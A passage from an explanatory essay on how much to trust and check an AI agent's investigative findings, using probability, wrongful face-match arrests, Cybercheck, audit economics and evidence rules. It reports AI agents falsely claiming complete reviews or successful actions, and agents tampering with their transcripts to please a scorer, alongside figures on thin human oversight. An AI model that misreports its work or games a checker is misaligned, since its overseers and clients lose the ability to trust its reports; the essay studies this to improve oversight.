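Say there is a 5% chance that the agent followed such a namesake. If the purchasing manager has no hidden interest, the three findings could arise from this mix-up (5%), or the agent could have followed the right man (95%) and met three separate coincidences (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in 1,000). The joint likelihood ratio is

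1 ÷ (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.001) = 19.6

rather than 1,000. The prior odds of 1 to 99 become about 1 to 5, and the probability of a hidden interest is 17% instead of 91%.

The formula has the same form as the one for DNA and sets the same kind of limit. The joint ratio can't exceed 1 ÷ 0.05, or 20, so ten more links to the same man would add almost nothing. Finding so many links should instead make the company suspect a mix-up. The chance that the agent would follow a namesake was 5% before the search, but it is 83% given three matching findings, because those findings are much more likely if the agent followed a namesake who really knows the director.

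The company gains far more by confirming the man's identity, for instance from his date of birth, than by collecting more links. If that check cuts the chance of a namesake from 5% to 0.5%, the ratio rises to 167 and the probability of a hidden interest to 63%.

These figures rest on several assumptions:

- The prior probability is 1%.
- All three findings are certain to appear if the manager has an interest. Each ratio of 10 therefore means a 10% chance of coincidence if he has none.
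- Coincidences about the right man are independent of one another.
- Following a namesake always produces all three findings, and is equally likely whether or not the manager has an interest.

Assuming that each finding is certain to turn up when a manager has an interest favours the case against the manager. Suppose instead that each turns up for only half of the managers with an interest and for 5% of the others, as in the example of the 10,000 companies. Each ratio is still 10, and without a mix-up the probability is still 91%. With a 5% chance of a namesake, however, the joint ratio falls to 3.4 and the probability to 3%, because a well-connected namesake would produce all three findings more reliably than a real hidden interest would. On these figures, the identity check raises the probability only to 20%.

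Pieces of evidence about the right man can also overlap. Two neighbours are fairly likely to appear in a picture of a street party, so once the company knows about the shared address, it learns less from the photograph. If the photograph is then only twice as likely with an interest as without one, the joint ratio for the right man is 200 and the probability is 67%.

The standard warning in law is *People v. Collins*, which the California Supreme Court decided in 1968. Witnesses to a robbery had described a couple, and the prosecutor assigned a probability to each feature, including one in four for a man with a moustache and one in ten for a Black man with a beard. He multiplied the probabilities and told the jury that only one couple in 12 million would fit. But men with beards usually have moustaches, so the features were not independent, and the prosecutor had no evidence for the individual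 figures. The court reversed the conviction.

### When the tool searches many people

Suppose the company drops its suspicion of one manager and has an agent compare all 10,000 people on its group's payroll with the supplier's directors. If the tool reports a false match for one person in 1,000, it will produce about ten false hits. If exactly one employee has a real link and the tool finds it, there are about eleven hits, and each has about a 9% chance of being the right one. If nobody has a link, there are still about ten hits, and the agent may present the most striking one as a discovery.

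The same thing can happen with a far more accurate match. In an example in Plus Magazine, one person in 10 million would match a bloodstain by chance. In a population of 40 million, four people are likely to match, three of them innocent. With no other evidence, a man who matches is therefore probably not the source of the blood.

Forensic statisticians have disagreed about whether a match from a database search is weaker evidence than a match with an existing suspect. America's National Research Council thought it was. The statisticians David Balding and Peter Donnelly argued that the match is just as strong, and perhaps slightly stronger, because the search also rules out everyone else in the database. *The evidential value in the DNA database search controversy* (2003) traces the conflict to the use of likelihood ratios alone and recommends looking at posterior odds. One can ask whether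 the person who matched is the source, which gives a large likelihood ratio but tiny prior odds, or whether anyone in the database is, which gives a smaller ratio but higher prior odds. Both calculations give the same posterior odds if done consistently.

Thompson and colleagues accept Balding and Donnelly's reasoning but point out that it omits laboratory error. Error matters most when the prior odds are low, as they usually are after a search. Searching a database makes some errors less likely, because laboratories handle the two samples at different times and often in different places, but it does nothing to prevent a misread result.

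An agent can also search widely for links between just two people. It might compare the manager's and the director's schools, clubs, former employers, relatives, holiday destinations and so on. If it makes 20 comparisons and each has an independent 5% chance of a coincidental match, the chance of at least one match is 64%. A report that mentions only the shared username looks the same whether the agent made one comparison or 20, which is why the company's instruction required a list of every search.

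A few people who resemble the suspect can matter more than thousands who don't. The conference slides *Interpretation of DNA evidence as a paradigm for speaker recognition* illustrate this with brothers, who share far more DNA than strangers do. If each brother has a one in 100 chance of matching and each unrelated man a one in a million chance, then with B brothers and N unrelated men, all equally likely suspects beforehand, the probability that the matching man is the culprit is

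1 ÷ (1 + B/100 + N/1,000,000)

Two brothers therefore create twice as much doubt as 10,000 strangers. For the purchasing manager, the people to rule out are a father, son or cousin with the same name, especially one who has lived at the same address.

### How much "nothing found" is worth

The agent's fourth finding was that there were no other links. A report of finding nothing is also evidence, and its weight depends on how often the agent would have reported nothing even if there had been something to find.

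The miss rates in OverclaimBench give a rough idea of how much an agent's silence counts as evidence that there is no defect. The rate was 58.2% when agents falsely claimed a complete review and 32.4% when they had opened every file. If we assume that agents never report a defect that isn't there, they are always silent when there is none, so the likelihood ratio in favour of "no defect" is 1 ÷ 0.582, or 1.7, for the false claims and 1 ÷ 0.324, or 3.1, for the reviews in which agents opened every file.

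A client who has only the report doesn't know which kind of review it describes. If every agent that opened all the files also claimed a complete review, pooling the two groups in Smyth and colleagues' counts gives 1,062 misses in 2,292 checks and a ratio of 2.2. If the company thought there was a 20% chance of another link, a report of "nothing found" with that ratio would lower the chance to about 10%. That reduction is useful, but it is far from proof that no other link exists.

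The ratio improves if the company finds out what the agent read. Agents that had seen all the relevant lines reported 83.2% of defects, so their silence had a ratio of about 6. Agents that had not seen all of them reported 1.8%, so their silence was almost no evidence. Suppose a second link is equally likely to be in any of the supplier's filings. The ratio is then about 1.4 if the agent read a third of them and about 4 if it read nine-tenths.

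Miss rates in an investigation may be higher or lower than in these tests of file review, and the ratios shrink if agents also raise false alarms. Repeating the search doesn't multiply the ratios, because runs of the same model tend to miss the same things.

### Arrests based on a face match

Police use of facial recognition shows the risk of treating a tool's lead as proof. The software compares a photograph with a collection of faces and returns the most similar ones, even if the right person is not in the collection.

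In November 2023 a man tried to lure a child at a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach, Florida. A search of this kind, run on grainy surveillance footage, put Robert Dillon on a list of possible matches. According to Common Dreams' *Florida Man's Wrongful Arrest Suit Highlights Dangers of AI Facial Recognition*, the police system could draw on tens of millions of mug shots and driving-licence photographs at its peak in 2021. Even with a false-match rate of one in a million, a search of 20 million faces would return about 20 false matches.

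The suspect was supposedly a regular customer, but Dillon lived more than 300 miles away. Someone who lives that far away is far less likely to be a regular than a local is, so this evidence had a likelihood ratio well below 1 for Dillon and should have offset much of the face match. Police arrested him in August 2024, and prosecutors later dropped the charges. In a lawsuit he filed in June 2026, Dillon alleges that the investigating officer treated the match as a near-certain identification and left evidence in his favour out of the warrant application.

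US marshals arrested Angela Lipps, of Tennessee, in July 2025 for bank thefts in North Dakota, a state she says she had never visited. According to Biometric Update's *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman*, her complaint alleges that a Fargo detective sought the warrant based on a match from Clearview AI's software without corroborating it. She was about 1,200 miles away at the time of the thefts and had no transactions that placed her in the state. Prosecutors dismissed all charges on 24 December 2025, more than five months after her arrest, and she sued in September 2026.

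The police in neighbouring West Fargo reportedly saw the same facial recognition match and declined to seek charges because nothing corroborated it. That detail, reported in Attack of the Fanboy's *How did an AI facial recognition match land a Tennessee grandmother in jail for months?*, comes from the woman's lawsuit. If it is accurate, the Fargo and West Fargo police weighed the same match differently. In March 2026, the city of Fargo acknowledged errors in the investigation.

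In Reno, Nevada, a casino's software matched Jason Killinger to a man the casino had banned for falling asleep there. Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police* reports that Killinger was carrying several identity documents, including a valid driving licence with his photograph and a different name from the banned man's. A police officer suspected that Killinger had an accomplice at the motor vehicle department and arrested him. The documents were strong evidence that the software was wrong, because face matches go wrong far more often than officials conspire to protect someone banned for something so minor. In a deposition in January 2026, the officer accepted that such an arrest needed corroboration and that he had none.

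In the most recent of these cases, Alain Vizcay Osorio spent time in jail in Kentucky after a face match linked him to cheque fraud. Prosecutors dropped the charges when he showed that he had not been at the bank. In November 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss his suit against the detective. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) quotes the judge as ruling that the constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". The judge also denied the detective immunity at this stage, but nobody has yet decided whether the detective is liable.

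Relying on a match can also lead prosecutors to lose a case. An Ohio judge threw out key evidence in a Cleveland murder case because it depended improperly on a Clearview search, according to The Record's *Prosecutors say they can't obtain murder conviction after judge throws out evidence*.

Researchers and campaigners count at least 16 wrongful arrests after face matches in the United States. This number can't be used to calculate an error rate, because nobody knows how many searches the police ran or how many mistakes went undiscovered. Nate Freed-Wessler of the American Civil Liberties Union says that police sometimes deliberately avoid noting that they used AI. The cases show that officers can find a match so convincing that they skip a simple check, such as asking where the suspect was that day.

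### Cybercheck's location reports

Cybercheck, a product of the Canadian company Global Intelligence, is closer to an investigating agent. Police enter basic details of a case, and the system is supposed to search public information and report where a suspect was at a given time. Its founder, Adam Mosher, testified that the process needs no human intervention. Wired's *This AI Tool Helped Convict People of Murder* (2024) examined more than a dozen cases and found reports that were demonstrably wrong or that nobody could verify.

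Akron police were investigating Phillip Mendoza over a shooting on 2 August 2020. Warrants for phone records had produced no evidence that he was at the scene. An employee apparently entered the wrong date, and Cybercheck reported "with 93.13 percent accuracy" that Mendoza's online profile had been there on 20 August. A later report gave the right date but was otherwise identical, including the time of day and the wireless devices.

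Global Intelligence stands by both reports, and the man could have been on the same street both times. But if the system would have produced this report for any date, the report is equally probable whether or not he was there during the shooting, so its likelihood ratio is 1. The "93.13 percent" doesn't help, because it isn't the probability that the system would produce such a report about a man who was elsewhere, and Cybercheck kept no record of how it calculated the figure.

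Mosher also testified that only one of some 2,900 location searches had turned out wrong. Several police users reported otherwise. An email provider told Ohio investigators that an account in one report had never existed. In Aurora, Colorado, a resident of more than 20 years said he had never owned the router that had supposedly detected a suspect. The tool was sometimes right. One report placed an abducted girl and her mother in Oregon, where police later learned they had been living. But the sergeant had been unable to get a search warrant with the report because it came without supporting evidence.

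A prosecutor in Summit County, which includes Akron, defended the reports in the cases that went to trial by saying they matched what detectives had found. That match would be strong confirmation if Cybercheck had worked independently. But in Mendoza's case, the police had supplied his name and the scene and asked whether Cybercheck could place him there. A tool that tends to confirm what its user enters will produce reports that match the detectives' findings whether those findings are right or wrong.

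The outcomes varied. Prosecutors withdrew the report on Mendoza two days before a hearing on its reliability, and he pleaded guilty in August 2024. His plea doesn't show that the report was reliable, since even worthless evidence can implicate someone who is guilty. In Texas, prosecutors withdrew a report during a similar hearing and still won a murder conviction, because they had threatening messages from the defendant's phone. Prosecutors in Boulder, Colorado, dropped their charges after the defence questioned Mosher's account of his experience as a witness.

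Two Ohio murder convictions in trials that used Cybercheck were upheld on appeal, but defence lawyers had not challenged the reports at either trial. Other Ohio judges excluded Cybercheck reports unless defendants could see the source code. In September 2024 an appeals court ruled that one such exclusion was a mistake, for reasons unrelated to whether the tool works. According to a news report in the AI Incident Database, a New York judge barred Cybercheck in 2023 because prosecutors had not shown that it was reliable. By October 2024 the Summit County sheriff was investigating whether Mosher had lied under oath.

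### Where the numbers come from

One objection to the supplier calculation is that its numbers are invented. The 1% is a guess, because nobody has counted how many purchasing managers under suspicion have a hidden interest. Laurence Tribe, in "Trial by Mathematics" (1971), warned that precise figures in court could also crowd out evidence that can't be quantified, such as whether a witness seemed honest.

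One reply is to try several priors and see what changes. The table uses the three findings and the assumptions already listed.

| Prior probability | No chance of a namesake | 0.5% chance | 5% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 50% | 14% | 2% |
| 1% | 91% | 63% | 17% |
| 10% | 99% | 95% | 69% |
| 50% | 99.9% | 99% | 95% |

The result depends on the prior, so anyone who states a single answer without one is hiding an assumption. But for every prior up to 10%, the identity check changes the result a great deal, so the company can decide to do that check without settling on a prior. It can also work backwards from a result to the prior it requires. If the chance of a namesake is 5%, the company must have thought a hidden interest 31% likely beforehand to end up 90% sure of it. A director who feels sure of the manager's guilt can then ask himself whether he had grounds for a prior that high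 before the agent started.

He should also ask where his suspicion came from. If it began when a colleague saw the photograph of the two men, the photograph is already part of the prior, and the company would count it twice by multiplying by the photograph's likelihood ratio.

The likelihood ratios are as uncertain as the prior. Ronald Allen and Michael Pardo argued in "The Problematic Value of Mathematical Models of Evidence" (2007) that such a ratio depends on which group you compare the case with. Sharing an address is rare among all pairs of men in the country, but common among company directors who use the same mail-forwarding office. The evidence doesn't determine which group is right. That is a good reason to find out what kind of building it is before giving the address a ratio of 10, and to use a range if that remains unknown.

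### Comparing explanations instead

Allen and Pardo defend a different account of legal proof in "Relative Plausibility and Its Critics" (2019). On their view, judges and juries compare rival explanations of the evidence as a whole and don't assign probabilities to single items. The side with the more plausible explanation should win a civil case. A criminal conviction requires a plausible explanation that includes guilt and no plausible explanation consistent with innocence.

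This describes how most people reason, and it can help them notice other explanations. Someone who asks "How else could all this have come about?" will probably think of the namesake, which they might never do if they just multiplied three ratios of 10. Killinger might not have been arrested if the officer had seriously compared the possibility of a software error with that of a conspiracy at the motor vehicle department.

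Defenders of probability reply that plausibility needs explaining too. An explanation presumably becomes more plausible the better it accounts for the evidence and the more likely it was to begin with, and the odds rule uses those same two quantities. The best explanation available may also be a poor one. If a hidden interest is 40% likely and two innocent explanations are 30% each, the hidden interest is the most plausible single explanation but is probably false. Allen and Pardo can answer that the innocent explanations may count together, but that begins to look like adding probabilities.

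In the supplier case, the two methods agree. With a 1% prior and a 5% chance of a namesake, the mix-up is the most likely explanation, at 83%. The probability that the right man was identified and has a real interest is about 16%, and the probability of three coincidences is less than 2%. The company can list the explanations first, then use rough numbers to see which ones it has to rule out.

### Can statistics alone prove a case?

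Even a correct probability may not be enough to hold something against a person. The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen gave a well-known example in *The Probable and the Provable* (1977). A rodeo has 1,000 people in the seats, but only 499 paid. The organiser sues one spectator at random, with no evidence except these numbers. The chance that the spectator sneaked in is 50.1%, and a civil claim normally needs only to be more likely true than not. Yet almost everyone thinks the organiser should lose. If he could win this case, he could win against all 1,000, including the 499 who paid.

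David Enoch, Levi Spectre and Talia Fisher offered an explanation in "Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge" (2012). A belief is sensitive if the person holding it would probably not have held it if it were false. If an eyewitness saw the man climb the fence, the belief that he sneaked in is sensitive, because she would probably not have testified against him if he had paid. Based on the numbers alone, the organiser would have suspected him just as much if he had paid.

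They think courts should care about sensitivity because of incentives, not merely because it is part of what philosophers mean by knowledge. If a spectator is liable because of how many other people sneaked in, buying a ticket does nothing to protect him, so the law gives him no reason to buy one.

Some replies defend the use of statistics. David Kaye argued in 1979 that an organiser who brings only a head count has usually failed to look for better evidence, such as ticket stubs or witnesses, and that this failure should make a court doubt his claim. On that view, 50.1% is the wrong probability once the court considers the missing evidence. Another reply is that refusing statistical proof can also be unjust. If 990 of the 1,000 had sneaked in, the organiser would lose to 990 cheats for the sake of ten honest spectators. Courts also accept DNA matches, whose weight is entirely statistical.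 Enoch, Spectre and Fisher can accommodate those, because a man who did not leave the blood would almost certainly not have matched.

The head count supplies only the prior odds. Nothing in the organiser's case is more likely if this spectator sneaked in than if he paid, so the likelihood ratio for him is 1. The company would have the same problem if it accused the manager because a survey had found hidden interests among 60% of purchasing managers in his industry. The survey could justify auditing every manager, but it would be no evidence that this one had done anything, and he could answer the accusation only by proving his innocence.

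Unlike the head count, a shared address is evidence about the manager himself, as long as the agent would not have reported one for a manager without an interest. If the agent traced someone else with the same name, it would have reported the address whatever the manager had done, and the finding is no more evidence about him than the head count is about the spectator. Someone therefore has to rule out a mistaken identity before the company raises the address with the manager, even if its other evidence already makes an interest probable.

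## Deciding how much to check before acting

Comparing two dates of birth to confirm the manager's identity takes a minute, but visiting the shared address may take an investigator a day, and reading every filing behind the claim of "no other links" could take a week. The company has to decide which checks are worth the time, and how sure it needs to be before it accuses anyone.

### What one check is worth

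Suppose the company will act on a claim unless a check shows that the claim is false. The check pays for itself if

chance that the claim is false × loss from acting on it × chance that the check catches it > cost of the check

The agent claims that it has requested the filing. In Advani's customer-service tests, about 7% of success claims were false. If the same rate applies here, relying on a request that never arrived would cost the company $2,000, and a check would catch the error 90% of the time, then the check is worth up to 0.07 × $2,000 × 0.9 = $126. An employee can look at the registry's site for a few dollars' worth of time, but a $300 letter from a lawyer would cost more than it saves. If correcting a caught mistake means paying $100 for a new request, the avoidable loss falls to $1,900 and the check is worth about $120.

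A 90% detection rate is plausible for reading a list of requests, but much too high for checks that need judgment. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with a coding agent. In some tasks, the agent's program contained a fault that the available tests didn't reveal. Participants fixed the fault in 28 of 71 cases (39%). At that rate, the check in the example would be worth only $55. Participants' confidence was not a reliable guide either, because they rated it at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of the cases where they missed the fault. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the fault and 5.8 minutes on the others, though some of the extra time may have gone into the repair.

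A client also has to decide how long to keep looking. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, treats checking as a search in which the chance of having found an existing error after V minutes is 1 − e^(−V/κ), where κ is the average time it takes to find one. Each minute is worth less than the one before, and the client should stop when another minute of checking would save less than a minute of later trouble. That point is

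V = κ × ln(q(c − R) ÷ κ)

where q is the share of drafts with an error, c is the time lost if an error gets through, and R is the time needed to repair one that the client catches. In Lijo's example, κ is 5 minutes, c is 600 and R is 10. If 7% of drafts contain an error, the client should check each for about 10.6 minutes. If 30% do, the client should spend 17.8 minutes. In both cases, about 0.85% of drafts still go out with an error, so in this model a better agent saves checking time but doesn't make the final work more accurate. Accuracy improves only when the agent's error rate falls below 0.85%, where checking no longer pays.

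The client has to know q to use the formula, and overrating an agent wastes more time than underrating it. With error rates above about 8.5%, a client who believes the agent is ten times more reliable than it is loses a net 33.5 minutes per task, including later trouble, while one who underrates it tenfold loses 7 minutes.

These figures depend on an assumed detection curve, but Lijo also tested what happens when an AI reviewer is told that drafts are more reliable than they are. Claude Sonnet 5.5 checked briefs that each contained nine figures from company filings, and 30% of the drafts had a wrong figure. When Lijo told it the true rate, no errors got through. When he told it the rate was 3%, it looked up about seven fewer figures per brief, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with an error. Warning it to treat the stated record as unverified did not solve the problem. A company that uses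 a second AI to check a report should not tell it that the first is reliable.

### What a sample can show

When a report contains many claims, the client can check a random sample. If a share p of the claims is false, the chance that n randomly chosen claims are all true is about (1 − p)^n. This chance falls to 5% when p is roughly 3 ÷ n, so if all n checked claims are true, the 95% upper limit on the false share is roughly 3 ÷ n. With 30 checked claims, that limit is still nearly 10%. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends this "rule of three" for drug trials in which no patient suffered a particular side effect.

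Small samples often miss occasional errors. Suppose 5 of a report's 45 citations are bad. A random sample of 5 would miss all the bad ones 54% of the time, and a sample of 15 would miss them 12% of the time. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one, the client would have to check 20. Sampling works much better when errors are common. GPTZero counted only 5 accurate citations among the 45 in a report that KPMG withdrew. If that count is right, anyone who had checked three at random would almost certainly have found a bad one.

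*AS 2315*, a standard from the American audit regulator PCAOB, defines audit sampling as testing less than 100 percent of a set of items to evaluate some characteristic of the whole set. But the company's decision may depend on one particular item. If only one of 45 citations is bad, and it is the one for the shared address, a random sample of 15 will miss it two times out of three, and the company would then accuse the manager on false grounds.

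The company should therefore check every claim that would change its decision if it were false. In the supplier case, that means the address, the two account owners, the people in the photograph and the manager's identity. The company can sample the background claims, such as the supplier's history, and check all of them if the sample contains an error. Sampling is least useful for checking the claim that there are "no other links". If one of 300 filings contains a second link, an employee who rereads 30 at random has a 10% chance of opening that filing.

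### When to act

Even after good checks, some doubt remains. Let P be the probability that the manager has a hidden interest. If the company accuses him, its expected loss is (1 − P) times the cost of a false accusation. If it holds back, its expected loss is P times the cost of a missed fraud. Accusing him is the better choice when

P > cost of wrongly acting ÷ (cost of wrongly acting + cost of wrongly holding back)

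If a false accusation is nine times as bad as a missed fraud, the threshold is 9 ÷ (9 + 1), or 90%. The figure of nine is a judgment about how much harm to an innocent person the company is prepared to risk, and no experiment can determine it. The English jurist William Blackstone wrote in the 1760s that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. Taken literally, his ratio gives a threshold of 91%. The company should count the harm to the manager as well as its own legal costs, because he would bear most of the harm from a false accusation.

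The table applies the 90% threshold to three results from the supplier example, all based on a 1% prior probability. It gives expected costs as multiples of the cost of a missed fraud.

| Probability of a hidden interest | Chance that the agent followed a namesake | Expected cost of accusing | Expected cost of holding back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17% | 5% | 7.5 | 0.2 |
| 63% | 0.5% | 3.3 | 0.6 |
| 91% | None | 0.8 | 0.9 |

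At a probability of 17%, the company should confirm the manager's identity and share the suspicion only with the few people who need to know. It can still take steps that do little harm if he is innocent. If needlessly requiring a second signature on the supplier's orders does a tenth as much harm as wrongly leaving it out, that step is justified once the probability exceeds 9%.

A 63% probability that the manager has an interest is too low to justify an accusation, which would be false more than a third of the time. The company should look for direct evidence, such as a list of the supplier's shareholders, and send someone to the building.

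At a probability of 91%, accusing the manager is only slightly better than holding back, so a small change in the assumptions would reverse the result. For example, a prior of 0.1% instead of 1% would lower the probability to 50%. The company should put the findings to him as questions and hear his answer before deciding whether to accuse him.

The threshold also affects what a check is worth, because a check has value only if some result would change the decision. Suppose a false accusation costs $90,000 and a missed fraud costs $10,000. At 17%, the company would hold back. An infallible identity check would reveal a namesake 83% of the time, and the company would still hold back. The other 17% of the time, the check would raise the probability to 91%, where accusing beats holding back by only about $1,000. The check by itself is therefore worth about $170, which is more than it costs to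 compare two dates of birth. It is worth more if the company will use the result to decide whether to pay for an investigator.

### Whether random audits deter an agent

Economists have long studied how much to check on people who know more than their clients do. *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification* (Townsend, 1979) describes a situation in which only the owner of an asset knows how it turned out unless someone pays to verify it. This helps explain why simple loans are so common. A lender needs to examine a borrower's accounts only if the borrower claims he can't repay in full. A client can also decide how much to check based on what the agent reports. An agent rarely gains by admitting a failure, so the client should put more effort into checking a report of "requested" than one of "could not do".

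People may also behave honestly because they could be checked. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) models an organisation as following the rules if k < ρ(F + L), where k is the cost of complying, ρ is the chance of detection, F is the penalty and L is the other losses that follow. An auditor who inspects 8 of 20 controls and recognises 80% of the faults among them has a 32% chance of catching a given fault, and a 69% chance over three audits. A 32% chance of being caught would deter an investigator from skipping some filings to save $400 if being caught would cost her more than $1,250 in fees and future work.

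An inspection game also models the client's choice of whether to check. If agents never cheated, the client would have no reason to check, and cheating would become profitable again. In equilibrium, agents cheat just often enough for a check to break even. That rate is the cost of a check divided by the product of the loss from cheating and the chance that a check detects it. For a $50 check, a $2,000 loss and 90% detection, it is 2.8%. The penalty isn't in this formula, so in theory a harsher penalty makes the client check less often but leaves the rate of cheating unchanged. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) calls this the "paradox of penalties" and cites laboratory experiments in which inspectors did check less when penalties rose, but offenders responded to penalties more than the theory predicts.

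Audits deter someone only if that person expects them and cares about the result. *Audit Games* (2013), which models a hospital checking who has opened patients' records, assumes that the employee learns the audit policy and chooses the best response. A software agent usually starts a new session with no memory of the client's earlier audits. It loses no fee when the client catches an error, and one client's complaint doesn't change the model. Random audits can still find the agent's errors, but there is little reason to expect them to prevent any.

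Checking can still influence some agents. A model can learn from being caught if developers train it against an auditor, as *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* does. An agent with a stored memory might read that the client checked its last report. A client can also say in the instruction that someone will check every claim. This is easy and may help, but it could also backfire, since some of OpenAI's agents in the Hugging Face incident tampered with their transcripts because they expected a scorer. Audits can also deter the firm that supplies the agent if the contract gives the client a refund for false reports.

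This makes auditing simpler for the company. Its checks don't have to be unpredictable, so it can direct them to the claims most likely to be false or to do the most damage if they are. It needs random selection only to estimate how often the agent is wrong.

### How much people check now

The available figures, most of which come from programming, suggest that people check less as agents produce more. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) finds little research on how people oversee AI in their actual work.

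*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose management wanted to double output with AI. The share of program changes that a colleague reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written comment from a reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. Each reviewer's load doubled. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise. The lost reviews may have achieved little, but automated review also expanded over the same period, from about 19% of changes to 84%, and He and colleagues warn that reversals don't capture every defect.

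*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that humans reviewed about 80% of the changes to open-source AI projects that showed no signs of AI use. The review rate for AI-written changes was typically 8.1 percentage points lower, but this gap disappears when the figures are weighted by contributor. Among contributors classed as "fleet operators", the rate was below 30%.

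*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) uses AI companies' own disclosures to estimate that staff review less than 0.01% of what the companies' internal agents do. At Anthropic, automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, and people read about 50 of them.

Many users approve an agent's actions one at a time, but this may be a weak check. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission requests. Most requests are harmless, so a high approval rate is expected. But when the company had 1,053 paid testers use the agent and replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command, only 13.6% refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic published these figures to promote an automatic check that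 blocked 89% of the same commands, and the testers had no files of their own at risk. Even so, the decline during a session is a good reason to ask people for few approvals. Users reject 39% of the plans the agent shows them, so they seem to pay more attention to more substantial decisions.

People keep checking where mistakes have serious consequences. *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* (2026) observes that lawyers now check AI-written briefs before filing them because the penalties for not checking outweigh the burden of checking.

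### Does checking cancel the benefit of delegation?

A client that has to check everything an agent does gains little by delegating the work. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) predicts that this problem will grow because the cost of automating work is falling faster than the cost of verifying it, and that some tasks may become too expensive to verify even though verification is possible.

Delegating a task to an agent may save little time even when checking the work is much faster than doing it, because the client also has to redo the work that fails. *GDPval* (2025), OpenAI's test of AI models on professional tasks, found that experts needed an average of 404 minutes to do a task and 109 minutes to assess a model's attempt, or $361 and $86 at typical wages. GPT-5 took about 4.5 minutes per task, and graders preferred its work to an expert's 39% of the time. If an expert reviews every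 attempt and redoes the other 61%, the average is 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or about 360 minutes per task, which is only 1.12 times as fast as having the expert do everything.

On these figures, delegation saves time if the client can accept more than 28% of the attempts. GPT-4o, at 12.5%, made the process slower. A model whose attempts were accepted 80% of the time would make it about twice as fast. Lijo calculates that even if GPT-5's attempts never needed correction, review time would limit the speedup to 3.6 times. GPT-5 dates from 2025 and newer models probably fail less often, but they don't raise this limit much unless review also gets faster.

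Sometimes the objection is correct and the client should stop checking. In another of Lijo's experiments, an AI reviewer checked a cheaper model's drafts and found nothing to correct, while the two together cost 2.2 times as much as having a stronger model write the brief alone. Across the study, the cheaper model produced 140 briefs without an error of its own, which puts its error rate below about 2.1%. Checking would have been worth its cost only if that rate were above 4.5%, but Lijo could know it was lower only because he had checked the drafts.

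Each check also takes less time if the agent quotes every source exactly, as the company's instruction requires. In Lijo's model, faster checking reduces both the errors that get through and the total time lost. But a clearer display may not be enough to make checking more accurate. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested a new way of presenting an agent's steps. People using it found errors faster and felt more confident, but they were not meaningfully more accurate.

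How much work delegation saves also depends on the kind of claim. The agent may have read 300 filings to find one that names both men, but an employee can confirm the finding by opening that filing. Confirming that the other 299 contain no link requires reading them all. The company can therefore check every link the agent reports, but for "no other links" it has to commission a second search or accept the statement as weak evidence.

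## Using an agent's findings in court, and who answers for its errors

If the company dismisses its purchasing manager, he may sue. The company may want to sue him or the supplier to get its money back. In either case, it would have to prove the shared address to a judge or jury who have no reason to believe an agent's report. An American federal court would want to know whether each piece of evidence is genuine and, if it amounts to an expert's opinion, whether a reliable method produced it. The manager's lawyer would also object that a model can't be cross-examined.

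### Showing that a record is genuine

The Federal Rules of Evidence set a low standard for authenticating evidence. Under Rule 901(a), the company needs only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that an item is what the company says it is. For a machine's output, the company can meet this standard under Rule 901(b)(9) by describing the process that produced the output and showing that it produces an accurate result. An employee could explain how the runtime records each page the agent opens, and show that the runtime's log matched the real pages in a trial run.

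She may not even have to come to court, because Rule 902(13) lets a qualified person certify a computer-generated record in writing. Rule 902(14) does the same for copied data, which people usually verify with a hash. But Judge Furman (2026) points out in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* that a certificate doesn't make the contents reliable. A genuine transcript can still contain a false sentence about the director.

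The manager might claim that an AI model generated the photograph. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, which Furman chairs, proposes changes to these rules and has drafted a Rule 901(c) for such disputes. Under it, the manager would first have to present enough evidence for a reasonable person to find that the picture is fake. The company would then have to convince the judge that the picture is more likely than not genuine. The committee is keeping the draft in reserve because few courts have faced the problem. Only 15 of 931 judges surveyed had reported such a challenge, according to Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026). For now the low standard applies, and the company could meet it with a witness who was at the table and recognises the scene.

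### Showing that the method is reliable

Expert opinions must meet the stricter standard of Rule 702. The party offering the opinion must convince the judge that, more likely than not, the expert's knowledge will help the jury, the opinion rests on sufficient facts and reliable methods, and the expert applied those methods reliably to the case. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1993), the Supreme Court suggested asking whether anyone has tested the method, whether other specialists have reviewed and accepted it, and how often it is wrong. An expert who relies on an AI tool has to answer such questions about the tool.

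The rules are less clear when no expert testifies. Furman gives the example of facial recognition evidence from a witness who merely "pressed the button" and has no idea how the system works. Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt, argues that no rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT concluded the defendant was guilty (abstract published in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem*, 2026).

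Most of the supplier findings don't need an expert. Anyone can compare two register entries, and a colleague who has worked with the manager for years can say that she recognises him in the photograph. But if the company wants to tell the jury that face-matching software identified the other man as the director with 97% confidence, it should expect to need an expert who knows how often the software is wrong with pictures of similar quality. The software's own percentage doesn't measure that error rate.

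### Why the hearsay rule doesn't cover machines

Hearsay is a statement made outside court that a party offers as evidence that the statement is true. Courts generally exclude it because the person who made it isn't there to answer questions, though there are many exceptions. Rule 801 defines a statement as something a *person* says, writes or means to communicate, so courts usually hold that a machine's output isn't hearsay.

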